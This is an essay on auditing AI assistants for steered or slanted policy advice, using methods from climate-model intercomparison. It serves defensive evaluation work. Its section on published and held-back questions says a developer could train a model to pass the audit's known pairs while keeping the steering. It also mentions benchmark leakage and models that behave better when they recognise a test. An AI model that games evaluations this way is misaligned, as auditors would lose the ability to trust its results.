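For language models, the first thing to fix is the exact version. *Poli-Bias* (Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues, 2026) shows how tightly researchers can control an experiment on open-weight models. It tested whether seven models judge the same act of war differently depending on which country commits it. The researchers recorded the precise revision of each model, used no system prompt, and stored every answer with a digital fingerprint that would expose later changes. They set the temperature, which controls how much chance enters the choice of words, to zero. At that setting, an answer got stuck in a loop in about 4% of the pairs of answers, so they regenerated both answers in those pairs at a higher temperature to keep them comparable.

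Commercial products are harder to test under identical conditions. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) compared six models, some made by Anthropic and some by its competitors. Claude, Grok 4 and Llama 4 ran with their system prompts, while GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro ran without one. Grok 4 had extended reasoning switched on, while most of the others had it off or low. Anthropic acknowledges that such differences might affect the results, and it had found that system prompts can appreciably change how even-handed a model is. Some of the gap between Llama 4's even-handedness score of 66% and Gemini's 97%, for example, could therefore come from the set-up.

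The ministry could run the experiment twice, once with each product as officials would use it and once with search off and the same short system prompt wherever vendors allow it. Running only the second version would be simpler, but it could remove what the ministry is worried about. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* leaves web search out of its test because separate systems find and select the sources. That makes sense for a developer studying its own model, but a ministry can't leave out documents that its supplier chose for the assistant.

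Each model should also answer each question several times. At temperature zero a model gives much the same answer every time, which is convenient but hides the range of answers officials would get at the normal setting. Anthropic warns that its results may vary between runs by more than its published margins of error. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026), which proposes a way to test models for particular uses, concludes that tests with few questions and few repeats cannot establish a small effect. Its test system withholds all scores until repeated runs have shown how much they vary. AIMIP's five runs are a reasonable minimum for the ministry, although the number it needs depends on the statistical test it will apply to the answers.

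Wording matters at least as much. Abboud and colleagues included a control in which they changed only the opening sentence of a prompt and kept the same countries, and the answers still differed substantially. They scored the unevenness within each pair of answers from 0 to 15. For countries in conflict or political tension, swapping the countries added 1.24 points to the score from rewording alone, so without the control they would have attributed all of the unevenness to the countries.

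A real slant can also vary in size with the wording. *Clash of Languages* (2026) reports that every model tested hedged more when arguing against a proposition than when arguing for it. The difference averaged 0.43 points on a five-point scale and had the same direction in all 16 languages, but its size ranged from 0.18 to 0.71. An auditor who had asked only in English would have found a much larger effect than one who had asked only in Swahili or Japanese.

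The ministry might therefore write each question in three ways and ask each version five times. That would increase the number of answers from 7,200 to 108,000, far more than officials could read, so another model would have to do most of the scoring.

### Paired questions

One of the ministry's 400 pairs might begin with this question:

> The government is deciding whether to guarantee a £50 million bank loan to Firm A. The firm would use the money to build a battery factory employing 600 people. Independent analysts put the chance of default at 5%, and in a default the government would lose the full £50 million. In no more than 200 words, advise the minister whether to give the guarantee.

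The other question is identical except that it names Firm B. (A real audit would use the firms' actual names.) A model that treats the firms alike should give the same advice, apart from chance variation.

This comparison is stricter than Anthropic's, which uses 1,350 pairs of requests written from opposing political viewpoints, such as a case for Republican healthcare policy and a case for Democratic policy. Those requests call for different arguments, so a grader has to judge whether the two answers are equally good. When only the name changes, the answers should match. However, the test is narrower, because many policy questions can't be paired this way. For example, replacing a railway with a motorway changes other facts too.

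A difference that appears when only the names are swapped may still have an innocent cause, such as Firm B's default on a loan in 2019. Abboud and colleagues acknowledge the same difficulty with countries, whose names are associated with a great deal of history. Their 32 pairs of countries therefore included 16 controls, eight of them invented and eight with no notable recent conflict. All seven models treated countries in conflict or tension less evenly than the controls, by between 0.50 and 2.11 points. The ministry could likewise include invented battery firms, and pairs of real firms in which the supplier's parent has no stake.

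A version with no name is also useful. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) describes a test in which models voted on real motions, first with no party attached and then with the same text attributed to different parties. The votes with no party attached give a baseline for each party. Suppose the ministry's assistant gives Firm A a score of 70, Firm B 62 and an unnamed firm 62. The eight-point gap between Firms A and B looks like favour towards Firm A. If the unnamed firm had scored 70, the gap would look like prejudice against Firm B.

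The results should list refusals in a separate column. One model in the country study, Qwen3.5-122B, rejected the premise of the question for only one of the two countries in 22% of the contested pairs, for instance by calling the events factually wrong. Much of its unevenness came from these cases. An average over completed pairs would leave out a case where the assistant advised on loans to Firm A but declined to discuss Firm B.

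The scoring rules have to be the same for every answer too. Abboud and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 grade each pair of answers twice, with the order reversed the second time, and checked its grades against those of people and a second model. Hiding the countries' names from Claude barely changed its scores. But graders can disagree about what fairness means. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair as even-handed when one answer was polite and neutral but didn't do what the user asked. The ministry should write down how to score such an answer before it collects any. It should also hide the firms' names from the grader and use a grader that isn't on its own panel.

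### Response tests

Paired questions give the same facts but differ in who benefits. A response test changes one fact by a known amount and checks whether the answer changes as it should.

To take part in CMIP, a climate modelling group must run a core set of experiments known as the DECK, which Dunne and colleagues describe as the project's "entry card". It includes an AMIP run, a simulation of 1850 to 2021, and a long control run with conditions fixed at 1850 levels. Modellers compare that control with two other experiments, one in which carbon dioxide rises by 1% a year and one in which it quadruples at once. CMIP7 adds three short atmosphere-only runs that measure how strongly each model's energy balance reacts to such changes. An auditor could similarly ask the same core questions in every audit, so that this year's models can be compared with last year's.

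Software engineers use the same idea, called metamorphic testing, when they can't say what a program's correct output is. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the method, explains that they instead specify how two outputs should relate. Often the outputs should match, as when someone rephrases a question. Other relations specify the direction in which the output should change. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) lists one in which adding emphatic adverbs to a sentence should strengthen the sentiment the model detects. Directional relations suit policy advice because people rarely agree on the right answer, but often agree on which way it should shift when the inputs change.

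The loan question becomes a response test with one change:

> Independent analysts put the chance of default at 20%, and in a default the government would lose the full £50 million.

Everything else stays the same. The expected loss rises from £2.5 million to £10 million, and a model asked to calculate it should give those figures. No formula says how far support for the guarantee should fall, but it should fall, and by about the same amount for both firms. Suppose the assistant's scores look like this:

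| | 5% chance of default | 20% chance of default | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm A | 70 | 65 | −5 |
| Firm B | 70 | 48 | −22 |

At 5% the assistant looks even-handed. It favours Firm A only by giving too little weight to bad news about the firm, which the ordinary paired question would not have revealed.

The ministry should also vary the facts independently of one another. Clark, Arcomano and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling the effects of sea surface temperature and CO2*, trace several failures of Ai2's earlier climate models to training data in which sea temperature and carbon dioxide had always risen together. For example, after an abrupt quadrupling of carbon dioxide, one model almost immediately produced a climate that should have taken years to develop. The researchers generated new training data in which carbon dioxide jumped at random every 30 days while the sea warmed steadily,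 and a model trained partly on this data handled both kinds of change. An auditor who takes questions from real applications can face the same problem. If Firm A's projects always create more jobs, a model that rates projects more highly for creating jobs will seem to favour Firm A. Using every combination of firm, job numbers and default risk avoids this confusion.

A model can fail a response test without having been steered. *Social Policy of Large Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment in which models divided up social budgets for Spain and Germany. GPT-4o and DeepSeek hardly adjusted their budgets from one country to the other, although the prompts gave explicit cues. That is a good reason not to let them draft a budget, but it doesn't suggest that anyone had tampered with them. Similarly, ignoring default risk for both firms would be careless analysis, but the ministry should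 worry about steering if a model ignores it for only one.

The expected direction can also be wrong. For example, a test might assume that more jobs count in a factory's favour, but in a town with a labour shortage they might drive up wages and hurt other employers. The ministry should agree the expected directions with outside economists before it sees any answers, and drop any test on which the economists disagree.

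### Published and held-back questions

AIMIP's rule against training on the held-back decade, 2015 to 2024, depended on the groups' honesty, because anyone could look up the weather of those years. Now that the results are out, researchers have begun working on the weaknesses they exposed. Yermakov and colleagues randomly hid some of the inputs from Ai2's model during training, so that it could not rely too heavily on any of them. This reduced the error in its warming trend for the held-back years from 0.28 to 0.18°C per decade. Such improvement is a success for climate science and much of the reason for holding comparisons. It is less welcome in an audit, where a developer could use a known test to learn which questions its model should behave well on.

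There is still a strong case for publishing the questions. A supplier accused of favouring Firm A is entitled to see the evidence and repeat the experiment. Outsiders also need to check that the auditor's questions are fair, since a secret set could be slanted without anyone knowing. Anthropic has released its pairs and grading instructions, and Abboud and colleagues provide their prompts, the models' answers and the grades.

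Recent evidence on leaked tests is alarming, though. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) examines four base models on 20 public tests of ability. When given one question from a set of programming problems, Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base answered it and then wrote out other problems from the same set with their official solutions, in one case reproducing a typing error. Across many such runs, it reproduced 96% of the set. When the researchers counted every leaked question as wrong, the model's average over the 20 tests dropped from 85.2 to 68.6, and it fell from first place to last. That adjustment is harsh, because the model might have solved some of the problems anyway. But two of the other models lost less than two points, so developers differ in how much test material gets into their training data.

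Leaks don't always distort results. *GIM* (2026), a test of tasks that combine several kinds of thinking, has both public and private questions, and the two sets ranked 47 model configurations almost identically, with a correlation of about 0.97. This is reassuring about those models on that test, but less so for an audit, which has to work even if only one developer out of nine has something to hide.

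That developer could leave the steering in place and train the model only to give matching answers to the 400 published pairs. The ministry would then measure a gap of zero.

A sensible compromise is to publish almost everything except the live questions. *M-GATE* (2026), a language test, releases its method, its results and ten to twenty sample grammar items per language that were never part of the scored set. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) mentions another option, in which a trusted third party holds the questions and runs the test. Either way, the auditor can publish a digital fingerprint of the held-back questions before the audit and the questions themselves afterwards. The supplier could then check the questions, and the fingerprint would prove that nobody had altered them in between.

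The ministry could also ask both published and new questions and compare the results. If the assistant treats the two firms identically on published pairs but favours Firm A on new pairs of the same type, someone may have trained it for the test. *Benchleaking* includes a similar comparison for programming. When researchers made small changes to 89 familiar tasks, Kimi K3.1 Pro's success rate fell from 84% to 68%, although the altered tasks may also have been somewhat harder. It is easy to put new names and numbers into an old template, but a determined developer could train on the template, so some of the held-back questions should have a different form.

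Held-back questions don't stay secret for long, because testing a commercial model normally means sending them to the vendor's computers, where the vendor may be able to read them. The ministry should try out its questions on the open-weight models it runs itself, send them to commercial models only for the real audit, and collect all the repeats within a few days. By the next audit, it should treat those questions as published, even if it hasn't released them. These precautions don't help if a model can recognise an unfamiliar question as a test and behave better because of it. That problem requires other methods.

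## Testing whether one model stands apart

Suppose the ministry's assistant scores the Firm A versions an average of 6 points higher than the Firm B versions, while the other eight models score them an average of only 1 point higher. That gap looks suspicious, but nine models will almost always give different averages, and one has to be the highest. The ministry first needs to know how much the averages would differ if nobody had steered any of the models.

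### Separating the sources of variation

Climate projections for the same place and decade also differ for several reasons at once. Hawkins and Sutton (2009), in *The Potential to Narrow Uncertainty in Regional Climate Predictions*, divided the uncertainty into three parts. Internal variability is the climate's natural fluctuation, which would continue even if greenhouse gases stayed constant. Model uncertainty arises because models respond differently to the same gases. Scenario uncertainty arises because nobody knows how much people will emit.

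They fitted a smooth curve to each of 45 temperature projections, from 15 models under three emissions scenarios, and treated the fluctuations around the curves as internal variability. They measured model uncertainty as the spread of the 15 curves within each scenario, averaged over the three scenarios, and scenario uncertainty as the spread between the scenario averages. All three were expressed as variances (squared standard deviations), so they could be added together.

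The main source of uncertainty depends on how far ahead the models project. For temperatures in the next decade, internal variability accounted for 40% to 60% of the uncertainty in most regions. By the fourth decade, differences between models dominated almost everywhere. By the ninth, the choice of scenario mattered most over much of the globe. Researchers can use this breakdown to see where more work would help. For example, better knowledge of the ocean's present state might improve a ten-year forecast but would do little for one that reaches to 2100.

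An auditor can split up the variation in AI answers in much the same way. In the ministry's design of three wordings and five repeats, the spread of the five answers to one version shows the effect of repeated sampling. The spread between the averages for the three versions shows the effect of wording, and the spread between the overall averages of the nine models shows how much the models differ. Each of these averages still contains some noise from the level below, which the ministry has to subtract. (The parallel with climate scenarios is loose, because scenarios describe different futures, while the three wordings should all mean the same thing.)

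The effect of wording can be large. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine models on 24 political issues with five prompting strategies. A model's stance changed with the prompting strategy in 98 of the 216 combinations of model and issue. Changing the language of the prompt had the strongest effect.

Hawkins and Sutton assumed that their three sources of uncertainty did not interact, but an auditor can't safely assume this about models and wordings. The assistant might favour Firm A only when the wording mentions jobs, and the ministry is looking for exactly this kind of interaction. The ministry should therefore look at each model's scores for each wording before averaging them.

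### Two tests of the assistant

After averaging over repeats and wordings, the ministry has one gap for each of the 400 pairs. Suppose the assistant's gaps have a standard deviation of 20 points. The standard error, which measures how far the average gap is likely to be off by chance, is 20 divided by the square root of 400, or 1 point. The average gap of 6 points is six standard errors from zero. Chance alone would almost never produce a gap this large, so the assistant is not neutral between the two firms.

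This calculation assumes that the 400 pairs are independent, but pairs built from the same scenario template may not be. Abboud and colleagues, who compared how models judge the same act by different countries, built many pairs from each template, so they calculated their margins of error by resampling whole templates. If the ministry had made ten pairs from each of 40 templates, and in the worst case all ten always gave the same result, it would have only 40 independent results. The standard error would be 3.2 points, and the gap would be only 1.9 standard errors from zero. Writing new templates is more work than putting new numbers into old ones, but it adds more evidence.

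The second test compares the assistant with the rest of the panel. Suppose the average gaps of the other eight models have a standard deviation of 1.5 points. A version of the t test designed for comparing one case with a small group gives:

t = (6 − 1) ÷ (1.5 × √(1 + 1/8)) = 3.14

The numerator is the assistant's distance from the average of the other eight models. The denominator is the typical distance from that average for one more model of the same kind, and it includes the 1/8 because an average of only eight models is itself uncertain. Eight comparison models give the test 7 degrees of freedom, and the p-value is about 0.016. If the assistant were just another model like the eight, it would land at least this far from their average, in either direction, about once in 60 audits.

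That figure is valid only if the ministry suspected the assistant from the start. If it had instead searched all nine models for the most extreme one, it would have had nine chances of a false positive. The simplest correction multiplies the p-value by nine, which gives about 0.15, too weak to support an accusation. The ministry did have a reason to suspect the assistant before asking any questions, because the supplier's parent owns a stake in Firm A. It should record that suspicion in advance, or the supplier can reasonably ask for the correction.

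The first test checks whether the assistant treats the firms differently, and the second checks whether it does so more than other models do. A model with a gap of 3 points would fail the first test, because the gap is three standard errors from zero, but it would not stand out in the second, where its p-value would be about 0.25. The ministry would have good reason not to rely on that model when choosing between the firms, but little reason to suspect its supplier. A model can also stand apart by being neutral. If the other eight all favoured Firm A by about 5 points because of its better press coverage, a model with no gap would be the outlier.

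Asking more questions strengthens the second test only to a limited extent. If each of the eight averages also has a sampling error of 1 point, and these errors are independent, sampling error accounts for 1 of the 2.25 points of variance between the models. The remaining 1.25 is real difference between models, with a standard deviation of about 1.1. Even with unlimited questions, the p-value would fall only to about 0.004 (or 0.036 after correcting for nine models), assuming the average gaps stayed the same. To lower it further, the ministry would need more models.

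The table shows how far above the average of the other models a model must be to get a p-value below 0.05, if the other models have a standard deviation of 1.5 points.

| Other models in the panel | Lead needed if the auditor named the suspect in advance | Lead needed if the auditor searched the whole panel |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5.3 points | 9.8 points |
| 8 | 3.8 points | 6.3 points |
| 23 | 3.2 points | 5.3 points |

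The assistant's 5-point lead passes only in the middle column with eight or more other models. So a model that does not stand out from a small panel may still have been steered. The test also assumes that the gaps of unsteered models follow a bell curve, and eight gaps are too few to check that.

A second steered model makes detection harder still. Suppose one of the eight has a gap of 6 points instead of 1 because its developer also favours Firm A. The average of the eight rises from 1 to about 1.6 and their standard deviation from 1.5 to 2.3, which raises the assistant's p-value from 0.016 to about 0.12. To guard against this, the ministry can leave out each of the eight models in turn and repeat the test, as long as it reports all the results.

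### Comparisons that have found national or political slant

Researchers have already compared language models to look for slant towards a country or political side. The most consistent finding concerns the Chinese developer DeepSeek. In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that the DeepSeek models repeated four times as many "inaccurate and misleading" Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American ones. The rates were low in absolute terms, though. According to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, DeepSeek V3.1 agreed with such narratives in 5% of English answers and 12% of Chinese answers in one dataset.

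CAISI had a stake in the outcome. It was carrying out a presidential plan that called for evaluations of Chinese models, and the Commerce Secretary announced the results as proof that "American AI dominates". This part of the evaluation also measured agreement with only one government's narratives, so it could not have detected an American model repeating the US government's narratives.

Other researchers, however, have found much the same about DeepSeek. In *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, DeepSeek consistently supported the Chinese government on issues where most of the other eight models took the opposite side. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) put 145 political questions to models from China and elsewhere. The Chinese models refused more often, gave shorter answers and made more errors.

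Pan and Xu also tried less sensitive questions, and the differences shrank. If the Chinese models had simply been weaker, or built for a different market, they should have done about as badly on the milder questions. Pan and Xu conclude that technology and markets can't fully explain the difference, but they don't claim to have shown that Chinese regulation caused it, because they observed only finished models at one point in time.

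A model can stand apart in one language and not in another, so a ministry that works in two languages should test in both. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* reports that this model, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, agreed with about 26% of Chinese Communist Party talking points when asked in Chinese, 7% when asked in English, and very few when asked in Spanish or Arabic. The think tank CEPA describes an audit in which the Policy Genome project asked six models seven questions about the war in Ukraine. DeepSeek's answers in English and Ukrainian were largely accurate, but several of its Russian answers endorsed Kremlin talking points or added misleading details.

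In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) asked 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures, in as many of the UN's six official languages as each model supported. The prompt asked the model to tell the user about the person, without hinting that anyone was studying the model's politics. In a new conversation, the same model then rated how positive its description was.

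The models differed both between and within regions. Google's Gemini gave more favourable answers than xAI's Grok about people associated with equality and the environment, and less favourable ones about people associated with national sovereignty and central authority. Teuken, a German model, was the clearest outlier when asked in French and Spanish. This was at least partly because its developers had openly steered it to reflect European values better than English-centred models do.

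Of the 2026 studies, *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) is the closest to the ministry's design, but it found something different. It tested 12 American and 12 Chinese models on requests for help in gaining power or reducing someone else's. Each request had a user from one country and an affected party from another, and a second version swapped the two countries. The study also included requests that shifted no power but that a model might refuse for other reasons.

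Martorell and colleagues looked at the requests where swapping the countries changed the model's decision. Comparing refusal rates would have shown almost nothing, because the rates for the American and Chinese sides differed by at most 1.7 percentage points. If 60 requests change in one direction and 40 in the other, the score is (60 − 40) ÷ 100, or 0.2. For requests that shifted power, the average size of a model's score, regardless of direction, was 0.14 above what chance would produce. This result is more convincing because swapping two neutral countries gave a figure of almost exactly zero, and requests that shifted no power showed no detectable bias.

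American and Chinese models leaned the same way, although Martorell and colleagues had expected the bias to follow the developer's country. When a request asked for someone else to lose power, with no gain to the user, the odds of refusal were 17% lower if the loser was on the American side. An outlier test would have missed this lean because the whole panel shared it. By contrast, the effect of language differed from model to model. Individual models refused much more in some languages than in others, but these differences largely cancelled out in the average across models, where refusal rates in the eight languages differed by at most 5 points.

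Buyl and colleagues found a link to the developer's country and Martorell and colleagues did not, which isn't surprising, since one team measured the tone of descriptions, the other counted refusals, and the models were about two years apart. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) argues that political bias in language models depends on the instrument used to measure it. It cites one study in which translating a German voting-advice questionnaire into English moved a model's position by 3.5 points, and another that placed 96.3% of models in the libertarian-left quarter of a popular political quiz. If nearly all models are in that quarter, a model that its developer moved to the centre of public opinion would be an outlier.

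The ministry should therefore test the kind of advice it actually uses, because a model's position on a political quiz may not carry over to loans for battery factories. *Hawkish AI?*, from the US think tank CSIS, comes closer to policy work. Its benchmark asks models to make foreign policy decisions, such as whether to escalate a crisis. Seven models differed notably in their preferences. DeepSeek-V3, tested later, tended towards hawkish recommendations, as did some of the others.

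These comparisons could detect different kinds of steering.

| Comparison | Steering it could detect | Steering it would probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| NIST on DeepSeek | A developer promoting the Chinese government's account of events | Steering for any other principal |
| Pan and Xu | Suppression of a topic through refusals, short answers or false ones | Accurate, full answers that emphasise one side |
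| Buyl and colleagues | A general tilt in how a model portrays public figures | Favour towards a particular company |
| Martorell and colleagues | More willingness to help one country's users against another's | Slanted advice that involves no refusal |
| Abboud and colleagues | Different standards for two countries that do the same thing | A supplier's slanted instructions, because the models ran without a system prompt |

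All five rely mainly on averages over many questions, so steering that acted on only a few of them could disappear.

### Hot models

A model can stand apart because it is right and the others are wrong. Climate scientists had to consider that possibility around 2020, when some models in the sixth phase of CMIP projected far more warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide than earlier models had. *How climate scientists should handle 'hot models'* (Zeke Hausfather and colleagues, Carbon Brief, 2022) reports that 18% of the new models projected eventual warming above 5°C from a doubling, and 27% were more sensitive than any model in the previous phase.

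The comparison alone could not show which models were wrong. The hot models might have exaggerated the warming, or they might have been the first to get some important process right. *Is equilibrium climate sensitivity clouding our judgement* (2024) mentions two plausible explanations proposed for their behaviour, stronger warming feedbacks from clouds and a different treatment of the small particles called aerosols. Hawkins and Sutton had warned more generally in 2009 that the spread of models' predictions, which they had measured, is not the same as the size of the models' errors. Weather forecasters had already found that the two are rarely related in a simple way.

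Evidence from outside the models settled most of the question. Several studies found that the most sensitive models poorly reproduced the warming already measured, and those tested on the last ice age poorly reproduced that too. A large review in 2020 combined temperature records, evidence of ancient climates and studies of individual physical processes, and put the likely range of sensitivity at 2.6 to 4.1°C. The IPCC then adopted a similar range of 2.5 to 4°C. A model at 5.5°C was therefore probably too sensitive. The same model would have looked more plausible in 2007, when the studies that Tebaldi and Knutti reviewed still allowed for such values.

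Many researchers had been averaging all the models equally. For CMIP6, this average overstated warming in 2100 by 0.2 to 0.7°C compared with the IPCC's own projections, depending on the scenario. Hausfather and colleagues suggested keeping only models that warm by 1.4 to 2.2°C by the time a gradual rise has doubled the carbon dioxide, the IPCC's likely range for that measure. This removes about 40% of the models, including some that warm too little.

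They wanted to keep the hot models. The evidence still leaves a more than 5% chance that the true climate sensitivity is above 5°C, and a planner who worries about the worst case needs models that simulate it. A hot model may also be good at something else. Drought projections for the American Southwest, for example, vary widely between models for reasons largely unrelated to their sensitivity.

Some climate scientists, including Bloch-Johnson, Rugenstein and colleagues (2022), objected to the screening. Their letter to Nature was titled *Climate impact assessments should not discount 'hot' models*. *How to judge a model beauty contest?*, a blog post, accepts the screen as a stopgap but objects that it doesn't explain why the models run hot. It adds that a model can match recent warming because two of its errors cancel, and they may not cancel in a different climate. The post suggests setting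 minimum standards on several measures instead of relying on one. Similarly, Hassler, Hoffman and colleagues (2026) write in *Systematic benchmarking of climate models* that such testing isn't meant to find the best model, since a model's suitability depends on its intended use.

The ministry is like a climate scientist who has the CMIP6 results but not the temperature record. Its assistant favours Firm A unusually strongly, perhaps because somebody steered it. But Firm A may also be the safer borrower, and the assistant may have better information about it than the other models.

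### Outside evidence for policy questions

Outside evidence about a loan guarantee arrives late or not at all. If the government guarantees Firm A's loan, it may not know for a decade whether the firm will repay it, and it will never know what Firm B would have done with the same money.

The ministry can still check the factual part of the advice, which is easier if it first expresses the slant as a factual claim. Suppose the other eight models lower their scores by about 20 points when the stated chance of default rises from 5% to 20%. If the scores fall evenly, that is about 1.3 points for each percentage point of risk. The assistant's 6-point preference for Firm A then has the same effect as adding about 4.5 percentage points to Firm B's chance of default. Credit analysts can examine Firm B's accounts and judge whether it is that much riskier than Firm A. If it is, the assistant may have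 picked up a real weakness that the question left out. If the firms look equally safe, that explanation becomes less likely.

A related check is to give every model the same full file on both firms, including accounts, past defaults and press coverage, and tell it to use nothing else. If the assistant's gap falls to about 1 point, its preference probably came from information from its training or something it had looked up. If the gap stays at 6 points, missing information probably doesn't explain it.

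Old cases provide another kind of evidence. A ministry that has guaranteed loans for twenty years knows which firms repaid. It could give the models the facts available at the time and see whether their advice would have turned out well. This is the nearest equivalent to testing a climate model on the twentieth century. However, the models' training data may include the outcomes, so the auditor would have to disguise the firms or use unpublished cases. The record also covers only firms that received a guarantee, so it provides little information about those the ministry turned down.

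Where there are no outcomes to compare with the scores, the ministry can ask several economists to score the same applications with the firms' names removed. The economists would disagree with each other, as the human reviewers of consultation responses did in tests of the government's Consult tool, and their average could not be treated as the correct score. But if economists with no stake in the outcome score Firm A between 55 and 75, the ministry needs to explain why an assistant scored it at 90.

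This evidence can't settle the part of a decision that depends on values. How much public money to risk for 600 jobs is a political choice, and economists who agree on every fact may still disagree about it. Buyl and colleagues argue that neutrality is itself culturally defined, so they mapped the differences between models without calling any position unbiased. The ministry can avoid much of this difficulty by publishing how much weight it gives to jobs, cost and risk. The auditor can then check whether the assistant applies those weights, without having to judge them. People who disagree about subsidies can usually still agree that the weights should be the same for Firm A and Firm B.

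## Judging what agreement between models shows

Suppose all nine of the ministry's models had called Firm A the safer borrower, and the assistant had favoured it no more than the others did. An official might conclude that Firm A is safer and that nobody has steered the assistant. Both conclusions depend on how the models came to agree. Their agreement would be strong evidence if each model had weighed different information, but only about as strong as a single newspaper article if they had all learned from that article.

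### The argument from agreement

Climate scientists often treat agreement between models as a reason for confidence. *What does it mean when climate models agree?* (Pirtle, Meyer and Hamilton, 2010) searched six leading climate journals from 1990 onwards and found 118 articles that did so. One influential study reported that 18 of 19 models projected a drier American Southwest over the next century.

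The biologist Richard Levins wrote in 1966 that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". He reasoned that every model simplifies, so every model is false in some respect. But if several models simplify in different ways and still give the same result, the result probably doesn't come from any one simplification.

Agreement between models supports a conclusion only if the models' errors are independent. Lloyd (2015), in *Model robustness as a confirmatory virtue*, gives an example of such independence from physics. In the early twentieth century, Jean Perrin estimated Avogadro's number, the number of particles in a standard amount of a substance, in thirteen different ways. The estimates converged, and it would have been a remarkable coincidence if thirteen unrelated methods had all been wrong by the same amount. By contrast, Pirtle and colleagues note that nobody should be impressed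 when very similar microscopes show the same thing on the same slide.

In *When Climate Models Agree* (2011), the philosopher Wendy Parker examines whether climate models meet the conditions under which their agreement about a hypothesis would show that it is likely to be true, justify much more confidence in it, or make the claim to have evidence for it more secure. She concludes that agreement among the climate models of the time did none of these for interesting hypotheses about future climate. Her conclusion is limited to the arguments she examined and doesn't imply that the models were wrong.

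Lloyd is the best-known defender of treating agreement between models as evidence. In *Confirmation and Robustness of Climate Models* (2010), she notes that every available climate model that includes greenhouse gases produces warming in the late twentieth century. In one IPCC comparison, 14 models ran 58 simulations of the century, and their results followed the measured temperatures fairly well. The models handle clouds, ice and much else differently, but in all of them greenhouse gases affect how the planet gains and loses heat. Lloyd calls this shared part the causal core. She argues that if the same core gives the right result in many different settings, those results are varied evidence for it.

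Her argument requires the models to match observations as well as agree with each other. It also requires separate evidence for the assumptions around the core. For example, ground and satellite instruments have confirmed that the models' values for water vapour are in the right range.

Lloyd and Parker disagree less than they seem to. Lloyd defends an explanation of past warming, while Parker doubts predictions that nobody can check yet. Lloyd also accepts that many climate models are variants of others and that models may agree because their builders share habits.

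Policy advice is closer to Parker's case. "Firm A will repay its loan" is a prediction, and an auditor can't examine a language model's assumptions one by one, as a climate scientist can examine assumptions about water vapour. So when nine models agree about Firm A, the ministry can rely on Levins's argument, but without most of the support that Lloyd adds to it.

Agreement on a final number can also hide disagreement about how to reach it. *Compensation between Model Feedbacks and Curtailment of Climate Sensitivity* (Huybers, 2010) examined 12 model runs used by the IPCC. Their spread implied a 95% range of 2.1 to 5.5°C for the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. But runs in which clouds amplified warming more tended to have weaker amplification from other causes, such as melting snow and ice, so the differences partly cancelled out. Without that compensation, the range would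 be 1.9 to 8.0°C.

The ministry's models could also agree on a score for different reasons. Two models might both score Firm A's guarantee at 70, one because it estimates no chance of default and the other because it rates the jobs as worth a large risk. The ministry should therefore ask for the parts of the appraisal separately, such as the chance of default and the value of the jobs, and compare those too.

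In *Contrast Classes and Agreement in Climate Modeling*, Dethier (2023) traces the problem to agreement itself rather than to the models, arguing that agreement is a reliable sign of confirmation only when the hypotheses under consideration exclude one another. "Firm A deserves a guarantee" and "Firm B deserves a guarantee" can both be true, so nine models agreeing on the first does not show which firm deserves it more. Dethier expects other ways of using the same models to be more informative. This gives the ministry a reason to compare scores on paired questions and to give little weight to how many models answered yes.

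### Model ancestry and weighting

For years, researchers normally gave each climate model equal weight when averaging their results. Critics call this "model democracy", and their main objection is that many of the models are related. Gavin (2018), in *Model Independence Day*, mocked the practice with a version of the US Declaration of Independence in which "all models are created equal" and have a right to a place in the CMIP average.

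Pirtle and colleagues, drawing on the historian Paul Edwards, trace how climate models are related. In the 1960s only four groups tried to build realistic global models. Writing a model from scratch took so much time and money that hardly anyone did it, so later groups commonly began with a version of someone else's. Former students or junior researchers from the original four started some of these later groups. The IPCC's 2007 assessment used 23 models, but these included older and newer versions from the same centre, and two Canadian entries that were one model at two resolutions.

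Related climate models tend to produce similar output. In *Climate model genealogy* (2011), Masson and Knutti compared how temperature and rainfall varied in different models, and used a clustering method to arrange the models in a tree. Models from the same institution ended up close together, as did successive versions of one model and models from different institutions that used versions of the same atmospheric component. Knutti, Masson and Gettelman (2013) found much the same in the next generation. Most of the newer models were strongly tied to their predecessors, and some also drew on code and ideas exchanged with other groups.

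Similar output doesn't prove common ancestry, though, because two accurate models will both resemble the real climate and therefore each other. Pirtle and colleagues add that two models can give the same answer for different and even conflicting reasons, in which case their agreement is stronger evidence than a comparison of outputs would suggest.

Choosing the best models for a task may reduce independence further. Pirtle and colleagues describe one study that picked the six models best at reproducing the South Asian monsoon, and another that picked the six best at reproducing Arctic sea ice. Only one model was in both groups. Presumably the models in each group shared something that made them good at their task. Neither study explained why its six models still counted as independent.

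An obvious response is to give unequal votes. An early proposal by Abramowitz and Gupta (2008) multiplied a model's performance by its distance from the other models. A later scheme, from Knutti and colleagues (2017), gives each model a weight proportional to:

exp(−D²/σ_D²) ÷ (1 + Σ exp(−S²/σ_S²))

D is the model's distance from observations, so a poor fit lowers the weight. S is its distance from another model, and the sum runs over all the others. An exact copy has a distance of zero and adds exp(0), or 1, to the denominator. A model with one exact copy and no other close relatives therefore has its weight halved, so the two together count as one model. The analyst has to choose the two σ values, which determine how strongly the weight responds to each distance.

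This kind of weighting makes sense when several entries are clearly versions of one model. It is less convincing when models are alike because they are accurate, since it then penalizes accuracy. It also needs observations, which are usually missing for policy questions.

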